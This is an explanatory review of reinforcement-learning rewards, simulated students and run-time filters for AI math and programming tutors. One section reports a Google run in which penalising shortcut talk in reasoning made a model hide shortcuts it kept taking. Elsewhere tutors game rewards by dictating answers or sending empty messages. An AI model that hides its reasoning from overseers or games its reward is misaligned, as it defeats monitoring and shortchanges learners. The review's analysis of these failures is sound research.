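LearnLM 2.0 Flash had the best score for teaching quality in these tests. It hardly ever leaked the answer, but it helped the simulated student little. With an earlier version, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, the student improved by only 1.5 points. The $\lambda$ = 1.5 tutor produced about 17 more successes per 100 attempts than LearnLM 2.0, but also 4 or 5 more leaks per 100 dialogues. A developer would prefer LearnLM 2.0 only if they considered one leak as bad as nearly four lost successes. That would be a strange choice for homework, although a simulated student's success is only a rough sign of learning.

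A heavy penalty can push a trained tutor the same way if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the student solves 2 of 8 attempts alone and 3 of 8 after good guidance, and the judge wrongly rejects a fraction $q$ of good conversations. Guiding earns 0.375 − $q\lambda$ on average, while a tutor that says almost nothing earns 0.25. Guiding is better only when

$$q < \frac{0.125}{\lambda}$$

That allows one false rejection in six when $\lambda$ is 0.75, but only one in 12 when it is 1.5. Before raising the penalty, a developer should measure how often the judge mistakes a good hint for a leak.

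TutorRL also does not reward giving help in stages. Two accepted conversations that lead to the same success earn the same reward, even if one tutor began with a worked example (H5) when a question (H3) would have been enough. To train graduated help, a developer could have the judge assign a rung to each reply and subtract a small amount from the reward for every reply above the help ceiling.

### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

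Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. A tutor model can use this reasoning, which is hidden from the student, to solve the problem or work out what the student has misunderstood. *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2026) introduces PedagogicalRL-Thinking, which extends TutorRL to reward this reasoning as well as its results.

In their illustration, a student says that the solution to 4x + 6 = 2x + 14 is 2. The tutor's private note says that the student is guessing and needs to slow down, and its visible reply turns to what the problem is asking for. An LLM judge scores such notes from 0 to 1 for how well they consider the student's understanding and plan the teaching. With this score as $r_{\text{think}}$, the reward is

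$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + 0.75(r_{\text{ped}} - 1) + 0.3(r_{\text{think}} - 0.6)$$

Perfect reasoning adds 0.12, about as much as one more correct attempt out of eight. The worst reasoning subtracts 0.18.

Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without the thinking reward. They also tried two prompts, a plain one and one based on the mathematician George Pólya's four steps: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back. They then gave both prompts to larger models that they did not train.

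| Model | Prompt | Thinking reward | Solve-rate gain, in points | Leaks | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B | Plain | No | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Trained 8B | Plain | Yes | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Trained 8B | Pólya | No | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Trained 8B | Pólya | Yes | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | None | 29 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pólya | None | 34 | 0% | 44% |
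| Claude 4 Opus | Plain | None | 33 | 12% | 62% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Pólya | None | 35 | 9% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain | None | 26 | 9% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Pólya | None | 39 | 11% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Plain | None | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Pólya | None | 8 | 40% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the thinking reward hardly changed the solve-rate gain or the leak rate. With the Pólya prompt, it raised the gain by 1.9 points and cut the leak rate by 4.2 points, but the Pólya prompt on its own had made leaks more common. Compared with the simplest trained version, the full method's gain is only 1.3 points higher and its leak rate only 0.8 points lower. GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that judge.

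Lee and colleagues attribute a much larger effect to thinking itself, because a fifth tutor that didn't reason before replying gained only 12.0 points. But that tutor was a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The results list no reward for it, and its scores are close to those of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in the TutorRL tests, so it may not have had any training. Lee and colleagues also give no tutoring score for the 8B reasoning model before training, so the benefit of reinforcement learning is unknown.

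A developer should try prompting an existing model first, because DeepSeek-V3.2 with the Pólya prompt beat the best trained tutor on all three measures, and GPT-5.2 never leaked the answer. Newer models may do even better. Training a small model makes more sense when a school needs a cheap tutor or wants to run it on its own computers. Gemini's result is odd, because a student who sees so many solutions should improve more, and it needs checking before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

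These leak rates aren't comparable with TutorRL's. Lee and colleagues define theirs as a share of tutor replies, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues count dialogues.

#### A warning from Google

A reward for good reasoning may change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%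 to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop writing about shortcuts. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* recommends putting as little pressure as possible on written reasoning, since a model may learn to trick whatever grades it.

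The comparison with tutoring only partly holds. Google's penalty discouraged a model from writing about bad behavior, while Lee and colleagues mainly reward signs of good teaching. If a tutor leaks the answer, the leak appears in the reply the student reads, so a judge can find it without looking at the reasoning. Shortcuts became clearly more common in Google's run, but leaks did not when Lee and colleagues added the thinking reward.

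The risk is greater for faults that are hard to see in a reply. Suppose a tutor writes in its notes, "I'll ask for 50 ÷ 2, because the student will get that right and the score will go up." A developer who reads this learns that the reward encourages easy questions. If a judge marks such notes down, the tutor may keep asking easy questions but write about the student's understanding instead of the score. Lee and colleagues found that trial and error made up 0.75% of the reasoning with the full method, compared with 2.66% in the simplest version. The difference could reflect better planning or only tidier notes.

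A safer default is to reward only what the tutor does in the conversation and what the student can do afterwards. Macina and colleagues remove the tutor's reasoning from the conversation before judging, so their judges score only what the student sees. A developer who does reward reasoning should check that the visible replies improve too, and should stop treating the reasoning as reliable evidence of why the tutor chose a hint.

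### Learning only which kind of move to make

An approach that needs less computing power leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small program to select what kind of reply the model should write. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) did this without graphics processors.

On each turn, Claude 3 Sonnet reads the conversation and answers questions about it, such as whether the student has gone off topic, asked a question or just repeated the tutor's words. These answers and measures of how much mathematics the student is contributing become a list of 25 numbers. The program uses the list to choose one of four moves: instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question. Claude then writes a reply that makes that move, using five examples as a guide.

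The program learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for making move $a$ when the student is in state $s$. Training brings each value closer to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the student's next state, and the last term is the value of the best move from that state. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for running out of turns, and 0 for every other turn. The discount $\gamma$ is less than 1, so a quick solution has a higher value than a slow one.

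Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A move that leads directly to a correct answer is worth 1. A question that only reveals what the student has misunderstood gets no immediate reward, but it is worth 0.9 if the next move leads to a correct answer. The program can therefore learn to ask such questions. But faster success is worth more, the reward doesn't penalise giving the solution, and the prompt Claude follows when writing these replies doesn't forbid it. The only restraint is indirect, since the five examples come from conversations written under an instruction not to state the solution.

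Nam and colleagues started with 3,000 simulated conversations about one average-speed problem. They found 500 situations where another move looked better according to the learned values, and had Claude write five new continuations for each. Adding these 2,500 conversations raised the share that ended in success from 74.6% to 82.8%. Some of that increase came from instructing Claude to keep writing until the student solved the problem.

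In 300 test conversations, the simulated student solved the speed problem substantially more often with the best version of the program than with a tutor that had only a prompt. That version used a cautious learning method that gives low values to moves that are rare in the data. On seven new problems, it had no significant advantage over the prompted tutor. A program that imitated the moves in the 2,500 added conversations did better than both. Learning from many problems might help the program do better on new ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

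The four moves are also too broad for graduated help. "Instruct" could mean anything from a small hint to a full solution, so the program can't learn how much to reveal. A developer could replace the moves with the rungs of a help ladder and use the help ceiling to rule out the highest ones. With only a few rungs to choose from, such a program might learn from real students, as Cordillera did with data from 64 people. TutorRL, by contrast, needs thousands of new conversations for every run, which is practical only with a simulated student.

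## Rewarding what the student can do without the tutor's words

TutorRL retests the simulated student on the tutored problem with the whole dialogue still in view, so the tutor gains by giving the answer unless a penalty outweighs the benefit. Jakub Macina and Mrinmaya Sachan, who helped build TutorRL, and their colleagues see this as a basic flaw. Their method, EDUARDO, published in October 2026, tests the student on a new question without access to the tutoring dialogue.

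### The test and the two gates

After a lesson on 3(x − 2) = 12 + x, the test question might be 4(y − 3) = 6 + y. The steps are the same but the answer is different, so remembering x = 9 doesn't help. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro create such variants by changing the numbers or the story in existing mathematics problems. The model then solved each variant again in a fresh conversation, and the researchers kept the variant only if this answer matched the model's first one. They also rejected variants that were too easy for the simulated student, or much easier or harder than the original. The dataset has 8,671 pairs of originals and variants. On average, the student solves 29% of the originals and 28% of the variants without help.

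Some pairs are very similar. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. Both numbers are multiples of 17,017, so a student who has factored the first already knows all but one of the second's prime factors.

Before the test, a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden", leaving only what the student wrote. If the tutor solved the equation and the student replied "Thanks, that makes sense", the student has nothing useful to look back on. If the tutor asked what the 3 multiplies and the student wrote "Both terms, so 3x − 6", the student can still use that line when working on 4(y − 3).

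But a student who copied out the tutor's solution still has the copy. During development, some tutors exploited this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. An LLM judge therefore also applies two pass-or-fail checks, called gates.

The correctness gate rejects a dialogue if the tutor makes a false statement, confirms a wrong step, never deals with a student's mistake or dictates lines for the student to repeat. It should catch a tutor like the one in the TutorRL tests that congratulated its student on the wrong answer to the calculator problem.

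The handover gate rejects a dialogue if the tutor gives the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. Hints phrased as questions are treated the same way, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor. The tutor may name a method after the student has tried the problem, or work through a different example (H5).

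If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the student's shares of correct attempts on the variant before and after tutoring, the normalised learning gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

when the student improves, and simply $p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}$ otherwise. A rise from 0.25 to 0.50 therefore gives 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If the dialogue fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 whatever the student does.

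| Before | After | Gates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Both passed | 0.33 |
| 0.625 | 0.75 | Both passed | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | Both passed | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | One failed | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | One failed | −0.2 |

The second row shows why the formula divides by the room for improvement. A student who starts at 0.625 can't improve very much, so a smaller gain earns the same reward.

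In the main version of TutorRL, a tutor that leaked the answer still earned credit for the student's success, but EDUARDO gives no such credit once the tutor has handed the answer over. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried a fixed reward for rejected dialogues, so EDUARDO's main change is the test for rejecting a dialogue. Macina and colleagues could use the same settings for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

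The reward also discourages long messages. Each message has a limit of 150 tokens (words or word fragments) for the text the student sees and 512 for the tutor's private reasoning. Going over these limits shrinks any positive gain. For example, if every visible message were 300 tokens long, a gain of 0.33 would shrink to about 0.17.

A typical run uses 100 updates and about 25,600 dialogues. It takes 10 to 12 hours on eight Nvidia GH200 processors, plus separate machines for the student and the judge.

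### Why the tutor kept handing over answers

Macina and colleagues checked whether the new test alone stops a tutor from giving answers away by retraining their 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part of the recipe removed each time. The last two columns show how the tutor's replies compare with those of human teachers in two collections of dialogues, as scored by the MathTutorBench reward model.

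| Version | Gain on a new problem | Dialogues with a handover | Wins over teachers, MathDial | Wins over teachers, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Retest on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

Removing the gates raised the rate of handovers from 31% to 61%, but the measured gain hardly changed. The gains for all four versions were within 0.03 of each other, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04. The simulated student gained about as much from copying an answer as from working it out.

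A model that starts with a habit of giving answers will probably keep it if reinforcement learning rewards those conversations as much as guided ones. Suppose a tutor holds 16 conversations about one problem, hands over the solution in eight, and gets a gain of 0.24 in every conversation. Under a method like GRPO, every advantage is then 0, so the rewards don't discourage handovers. With the gates, the eight handovers get a reward of −0.2 and the average falls to 0.02. The guided conversations are now 0.22 above average and the handovers 0.22 below, so training makes handovers less common.

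Telling may be harmless only when the student is a language model, which is good at using a copied solution as a pattern for the next problem. A person who copies without thinking may remember very little. With a more realistic student, telling might therefore be harmful even without a gate.

The gates didn't work as well when the test used the original problem. The tutor handed over the solution in 47% of dialogues, probably because doing so again earned a reward whenever the judge missed it. The 13% in the last row isn't a success, because 27% of that tutor's messages were empty and 40% of its dialogues ended early when they reached the length limit. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and at one size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

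Students seem to benefit from another attempt at the problem, whatever the tutor does. Most of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's messages were empty, and its student still gained 0.10. During development, some tutors learned to exploit this by sending empty messages. To measure the tutor's own contribution, a developer could run the same dialogues with a tutor that only writes "Go on" and subtract its student's gain.

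### How the largest model compares

The 27-billion-parameter tutor started from Qwen3.8-27B, which was already good at tutoring. Training raised its win rate over human teachers on MathDial from 82% to 89%, compared with 75–78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On Eedi, the tutor's win rate fell slightly, from 84% to 82%.

It gave the full solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, compared with 5–7% for the two Gemini models. Its score for factual correctness in full dialogues fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5, despite the correctness gate.

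Macina and colleagues also tested the tutor on 100 situations from TutorMoments. In the table, the first figure is for a plain prompt and the second is for a prompt that explains what the benchmark scores.

| Tutor | Appropriate support | Appropriate challenge | Avoiding over-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 96%, 98% | 44%, 67% | 76%, 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 60%, 90% | 31%, 60% | 52%, 81% |
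| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83%, 98% | 48%, 92% | 67%, 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94%, 92% | 31%, 83% | 75%, 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85%, 94% | 40%, 79% | 71%, 91% |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO scored highest for support and for avoiding over-help, but it led Gemini 3.5 Flash by only a point or two, which means little with so few situations. Once the prompt explained the scoring, the frontier models clearly overtook it on challenge and avoiding over-help.

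With the better prompt, the untrained Qwen model scored higher on challenge and on avoiding over-help than the trained model did with the plain prompt. When both models had the better prompt, the trained model scored 5 to 8 points higher on each measure. This prompt describes the benchmark's own criteria, so it may help less with real students, but describing the desired tutoring well is an easy first step.

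Training may still be worthwhile for a school that wants to run its own tutor. EDUARDO's weights are public, and with the plain prompt it used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per message, compared with 369 to 886 for the frontier models. Students should therefore wait less for replies. The reward's length budgets directly encourage some of this brevity.

The 4-billion-parameter tutor's win rate on MathDial rose from 30% to 78%, but some of that improvement came from learning to finish a message. The untrained version often used its whole allowance on reasoning and sent nothing. At 14 billion parameters, training cut handovers from 98% to 32% but left the win rate almost unchanged.

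### What the tutor learned and what it stopped doing

Macina and colleagues had a judge classify the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves in TutorMoments, before and after training.

| Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

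In one example, a student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. Katie's sequence adds 2 each time, and Tom's doubles. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to select. The trained model asked the student for the key difference, and the student explained that one sequence adds while the other multiplies.

The gates discourage explaining and supplying answers, so the decline in both isn't surprising. Asking for justification isn't part of the reward, but it became more common. The researchers suggest this happened because it gets students to write down reasoning they can use in the test.

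That is plausible, but the tutor's training also encouraged the move in two other ways. The training prompt included the point that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, and the correctness gate penalised asking students to repeat the tutor's words. The experiment doesn't separate these influences from the effect of rewarding learning gain, so it is weaker evidence that the tutor learned the move from the reward alone.

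Setting independent work fell to 0.0% of moves. Such work is a form of fading, and its benefits usually come later. A student who struggles through today's exercise alone may need less help with the next few, but a training dialogue ends after one problem.

Suppose that guiding a student through every step produces a gain of 0.33 on each exercise, while stepping back produces 0.25 on the first exercise, then 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 as the student becomes more independent. Over four exercises, stepping back produces a total gain of 1.60, compared with 1.32 for guiding. But guiding produces the larger gain on the first exercise, so a reward based only on that exercise trains the tutor to keep guiding.

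To reward fading, a developer would need episodes with several exercises and a test at the end. The simulated student would also have to improve from one exercise to the next, but its weights never change, so it could carry over only what it had written earlier. Each episode would take several times as much computing. The developer could use less computing by leaving fading to the program that sets the help ceiling, and that program could also assign independent exercises.

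### Why TutorRL's leak rate jumped to 83%

Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL-7B, the public version of the earlier tutor. It gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, whereas Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported a leak rate of 25% or less for every version they trained to avoid leaks.

The public description of the model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, says it is a version that doesn't write out its reasoning, but doesn't give the size of the penalty. The description presents the model as a tutor that withholds solutions, which suggests that it was trained with a penalty. If it was instead the version trained without one, 83% would be unsurprising, since that version leaked in 89.5% of dialogues in the original test.

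The choice of version can't explain the whole gap, because the figure for the untrained Qwen model also rose, from 29% in the original test to 93% in the new one. Both tests took their problems from the same subset of a larger collection, so the problems are unlikely to explain the gap.

A stricter definition of a leak is the most likely explanation. The original judge mainly rejected tutors that gave the full answer immediately or did the key steps without involving the student. Under the handover gate's rules, a tutor fails if even one leading question supplies the key step, and the test judge presumably applied similar rules. The TutorRL dialogue about the calculator would fail under these rules because the tutor supplies the key step, 9², and leaves the student only the arithmetic.

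The two tests also used different judge models and different prompts for the tutor and student. Running both judges on the same saved dialogues would show how much of the gap comes from the judging. Until someone does that, the two sets of leak rates aren't comparable. Within the new test, the released tutor's leak rate was 10 points lower than that of the model it started from. This is a much smaller improvement than the original figures suggest for most versions with a penalty.

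### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Neither TutorRL nor EDUARDO has evidence from real students. EDUARDO did well on conversations taken from human tutoring and with a simulated student it hadn't trained with, so it hasn't merely learned to exploit one model. But those tests used judges or reward models to score the teaching, and none measured what a person learned.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares simulated students with the middle-school pupils in Eedi's chats. At each point in a real conversation, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil had written. They adapted one of their prompts from TutorRL's.

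| Simulated student | Same type of message | Right or wrong when the pupil was | Same mistake as the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with TutorRL's prompt, adapted | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on real pupils | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |
| The same model after DPO | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |

The last column covers only cases where the pupil made a mistake, and even the fine-tuned models rarely made the same one. DPO trained the model on an average of seven measures of realism. It made the model slightly worse at matching pupils' mistakes but improved most of the other measures. A tutor that practises with such a student may get little experience of the errors it will meet in a classroom.

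Predicting an exact mistake is a demanding test, because the same pupil might make a different one on another day. Another useful test would be whether simulated students make each common mistake about as often as real pupils do. The study also didn't test EDUARDO's student, a Llama model whose mistakes are genuine but may not resemble a 12-year-old's.

Models prompted to act as students may also be too cooperative. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, found that models told to extract an answer from a tutor often solved the problem themselves or cooperated with the tutor instead.

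#### Training a copy of each student

A more ambitious approach is to train a separate simulator for each student. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For each subject, they first trained a model on many people's records, then trained a copy of it on each individual's records. This helps because one person's records are rarely enough to train a model.

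They tested the simulators for fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how closely a simulator's response matches what the student did, for example by choosing the same chess move. Responsiveness is whether the simulator corrects a mistake after receiving a tutor's guidance.

| Simulated chess player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Maia2, which predicts moves by skill level | 0.45 | 0.27 |
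| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |

In chess, GPT-5.4 followed guidance fairly well but was poor at imitating individual players. Maia2 was much better at imitation but cannot take a tutor's explanation as input. StudentSim did best on both measures, and also beat GPT-5.4 on both in English and mathematics.

Yang and colleagues then used a StudentSim simulator to provide the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than both a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and the starting model without reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a better simulator can produce a tutor that experts rate more highly, but the study didn't test whether players improved.

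The responsiveness score also has a weakness, because it counts how often the simulator, rather than the real student, reaches the correct response. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterward, so there was no real student reaction to compare. Real students misunderstand hints and repeat mistakes, so a score close to 1 may mean that the simulator is too easy to teach. If a developer rewarded a tutor for responsiveness alone, the tutor would probably score highest by naming the best move, which is the problem EDUARDO is meant to fix.

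#### Five ways a simulator can flatter a tutor

Adak and colleagues list five hazards in training or testing tutors with simulated students. EDUARDO avoids some of them, but not all.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | How it applies to EDUARDO |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The student pretends to be lost, then recovers too easily | Its student makes real errors and has no instruction to act confused |
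| Answer leakage | The student has knowledge that a real learner wouldn't | It doesn't see the solution, but its training included far more mathematics than a pupil has met |
| Profile leakage | A written profile dictates the student's answers | It has no profile |
| Shared biases | Related models play the student, set the reward or judge the result | Training uses a Llama student and a Qwen judge, but the TutorMoments student and judge are both Gemini models |
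| Unrealistic learning | The student responds to teaching differently from real people | Nobody has compared its response to hints with that of real pupils |

The last hazard matters most for graduated help, because the tutor has to learn which hint works. A simulator might predict exam scores accurately and still be useless for teaching the tutor this. Adak and colleagues therefore recommend checking how a simulated student changes after different tutor actions, as well as whether its messages look realistic.

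A small classroom experiment could provide that check. Pupils who write 3x − 2 = 12 + x would randomly receive either a leading question or a worked example, then try a new equation alone. The developer would run the same comparison with the simulated student. If pupils learn more from the example but the simulated student does better with the question, training on that simulation will teach the tutor to choose the wrong hint.

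## Enforcing a limit on help while the tutor is running

Training makes leaks less likely but doesn't prevent them. Even with TutorRL's heaviest penalty, leaks still occurred in 5.4% of dialogues. The simulated student in those tests was cooperative, and a frustrated student with a deadline will push harder.

Prompts have the same weakness. Staff of CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, instructed its chatbot, the CS50 Duck, not to give students code solutions. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched about 10 million of the chatbot's messages and found blocks of code in 22% of replies and 48% of conversations. When the course moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the share of replies with code rose from 20% to 25%. The researchers blame "instruction dilution", in which a model stops following some of the rules in a long prompt. A block of code may be a harmless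 example, but they report that many examples needed only small changes to become a complete solution.

Newer models follow instructions better, and GPT-5.2 never leaked the answer in the tests by Lee and colleagues. When a model still leaks answers, a separate check is useful because it doesn't rely on the model resisting the student, and the developer can test it on its own.

### From the student's record to the reply

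In Pisan's system, ordinary program code sets the help ceiling before the tutor writes anything. It uses the student's record, not their words, so pleading doesn't raise the ceiling. Students with weaker records get a higher ceiling. If a question involves several skills, the code uses the student's weakest one. A student who shows faulty code gets a ceiling of at least H4, a description in words, however strong their record.

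A small model reads the message and labels the type of request and the skills it involves. A wrong label can therefore change the limit on help, but only the instructor's setting can allow a full solution.

The program adds the limit on help to the tutor's prompt as a short instruction, and the tutor drafts a reply. A fixed rule then removes any solution code from the draft. When the limit allows no code, the rule also removes fragments, such as the first line of a function. Nothing the student says can change the rule, but the rule can't detect a solution explained in plain English.

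An LLM judge covers that gap by checking risky drafts, such as replies about code when the ceiling bans code. It receives the ceiling, the draft and any course material the tutor used, but not the student's message. It can approve the draft, return it for revision or block it, and must give a reason. The tutor can revise once. If the new version still contains banned code, the student gets a stock reply pointing to something useful. Pisan doesn't describe a second check by the judge, so a revision that still gave the fix in prose might get through.

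Suppose the student whose loop gives 10 instead of 15 has a strong record and asks the tutor to fix the code. The record alone would set the ceiling at H3, but showing the code raises it to H4. The tutor drafts "Your range stops one short, so change n to n + 1." The draft has no block of code to remove, but the judge flags it for revision because it states the fix. The student sees the revised reply, "When n is 5, what is the last value of i?"

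Pisan prefers revising to refusing because refusals drive students to unrestricted chatbots. Revising also does less harm when the judge wrongly rejects a good hint, because the student gets another hint after a slightly longer wait, whereas a refusal would leave an honest student with nothing.

### Tuning the limits

Pisan set four criteria for the finished tutor:

- No solution code reaches the student in tests designed to extract it.
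- The judge revises at most 5% of replies to honest requests, and the system blocks none of them.
- At least 95% of replies stay within the ceiling when students press for more.
- No student passes an exam by manipulating the tutor or because the grading fails.

Ordinary software tests covered the first and last criteria. For the other two, scripted students talked to the live system. Some were honest and stuck, while others demanded the code or tried to get around the rules. A stronger model checked whether the replies had stayed within the limit on help.

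| Run | Honest requests revised | Replies within the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% (about 77% after correction) |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

Half of the apparent ceiling violations in the first run came from a fault in the test. The stronger model hadn't received the course material that the live judge had seen, so it counted legitimate citations as failures. The real violations were mostly pieces of code, such as templates with blanks, that the tutor gave to students who kept demanding a solution. Tightening the code rule stopped these.

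Honest students with strong records had such a low ceiling on help that any useful debugging hint exceeded it. Pisan introduced the H4 minimum for students who show code, but 43% of honest requests were still revised in the second run.

The causes became clear only when the system recorded the judge's reasons. In two-thirds of the remaining cases, the tutor had invented a citation because it was instructed to support every claim about the course with course material, even when it had found none. In the rest, the small model had labelled a request for help with code as a question instead of an attempt, so the H4 minimum didn't apply. Pisan told the tutor to cite only material it had retrieved, and extended the minimum to all questions about code. A developer who saw only the 43% might have made the judge more lenient and missed the invented citations.

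In later runs, the tutor tended to name the exact bug in prose, so new instructions prohibited this on the low rungs. The judge also rejected a reply to an honest student because the judge mistook a general programming fact for an unsupported claim about the course. Pisan narrowed the judge's rule to cover only claims about the course.

The final scores come from runs of only about two dozen scripted turns each. Even 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%. A developer would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

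Pisan also tuned the system on the same scripts used to score it, so the scores may not hold for other scripts. In Kadir's work, a rule-based checker tuned on 200 examples made no mistakes on them but missed every leak in a new set of a different kind. A developer should keep some scripts back for a final test.

The four criteria also don't test whether the tutor helps enough. A tutor that answered every message with "Keep going, you're close" would probably meet all of them. A fifth criterion could require that a stuck student gets a hint from a suitable rung. Only language models judged the replies, and no students took part.

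### Replacing replies with stock text

Kadir's system also uses trusted code to set how much the tutor may reveal, then checks the draft. But if the draft fails, the system sends the student a fixed reply written for that level of help instead of revising the draft. The strict filter, which replaced nearly every reply in the test described earlier, lowered average helpfulness from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

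A version with only the rule-based checker replaced 503 of the 599 replies and reduced the leaks from 181 to 11. Adding a language model to check the meaning of the replies made no reliable difference, leaving 14 leaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tutoring prompt and no filter leaked 19 times and scored 1.90 for helpfulness. The comparison isn't exact because the filtered replies came from a different model, but a tutor that rarely leaks without a filter seems much better for students than a heavily filtered one.

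Kadir fixed the plan for a second test before running it. The test used 480 conversations in which the student tried to get the answer, covering 40 new problems. The filter reduced conversations with a leak from 42 to 8, but it used a stock reply on 336 of 800 turns.

Human raters found more leaks than the language models did. At least two of the three raters saw a leak in 32 of 117 unfiltered conversations and 16 of 119 filtered ones. The panel of models had caught only about a tenth of these. The raters were few and often disagreed, but a developer shouldn't assume a tutor has no leaks just because models flagged none.

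The two systems were tested in different ways and on different subjects, so their results can't establish that revising a rejected draft works better than replacing it. A developer could compare the two procedures by running the same rejected drafts through both and asking teachers to judge the replies.

### Prompts in course tools

CodeHelp, a tool for programming classes, has a prompt that forbids example code, but the models available at the time often ignored it (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, *CodeHelp*, 2023). The tool therefore generates two drafts and keeps the one that better avoids code blocks and words the teacher has banned. If that draft still contains a code block, another model rewrites it.

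Removing the code from a reply doesn't always remove the answer. In one example from Liffiton and colleagues, a student tries to delete a character from a word with a method that doesn't exist. The reply names the right method, explains what to put in it and writes out the exact call within a sentence. They present this as effective help, but under a low limit it would be too much, like the prose fixes that Pisan's tutor gave.

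CodeHelp treats each request separately because the risk of a bad reply grows over a long conversation. As a result, students can't ask a follow-up question about a hint they didn't understand. In the survey of 45 students, 80% agreed that the tool helped them complete their work, but 14 mentioned difficulty using it, often because they didn't know what to ask.

Eastwood and colleagues tested chatbots with similar prompts in late 2025. Students sent an average of 11.1 messages per problem to the chatbot that only asked questions and couldn't see the exercise, while the other groups averaged 4.1 to 5.1. A strict tutor therefore needs to see the exercise and the student's work, or honest students will spend much of their time explaining the problem.

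*Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CS50 Duck originally combined its prompt with a check for attempts to manipulate the model. The tutor also gave students ten messages to start with and one more every three minutes. This limit controls how often students can ask for help, but not how much each reply reveals.

To reduce over-help in the Duck's drafts, the course tried a new prompt instructing it to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. Teaching staff preferred the new prompt for requests to write code, by 54% to 41%, but the original for debugging, by 53% to 46%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the Duck helped too readily with the original prompt and often helped too little with the new one.

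They then tried adding four example conversations to the prompt, and separately fine-tuned a model on 50 conversations. Staff preferred each version to the original about 60% of the time, with no clear difference between the two. These comparisons don't show whether code became less common, and the papers that CS50 lists include no newer count. Larkin reported in *Taming the Duck, for starters* (September 2026) that David Malan, who teaches the course, considered its AI tutor a net positive and getting better.

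### Choosing between training and run-time checks

None of these studies compares a trained tutor with run-time checks on the same students. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of AI tools in computing education, calls for randomised trials of different limits on help. Until such trials exist, a developer has to weigh the practical differences between training and run-time checks.

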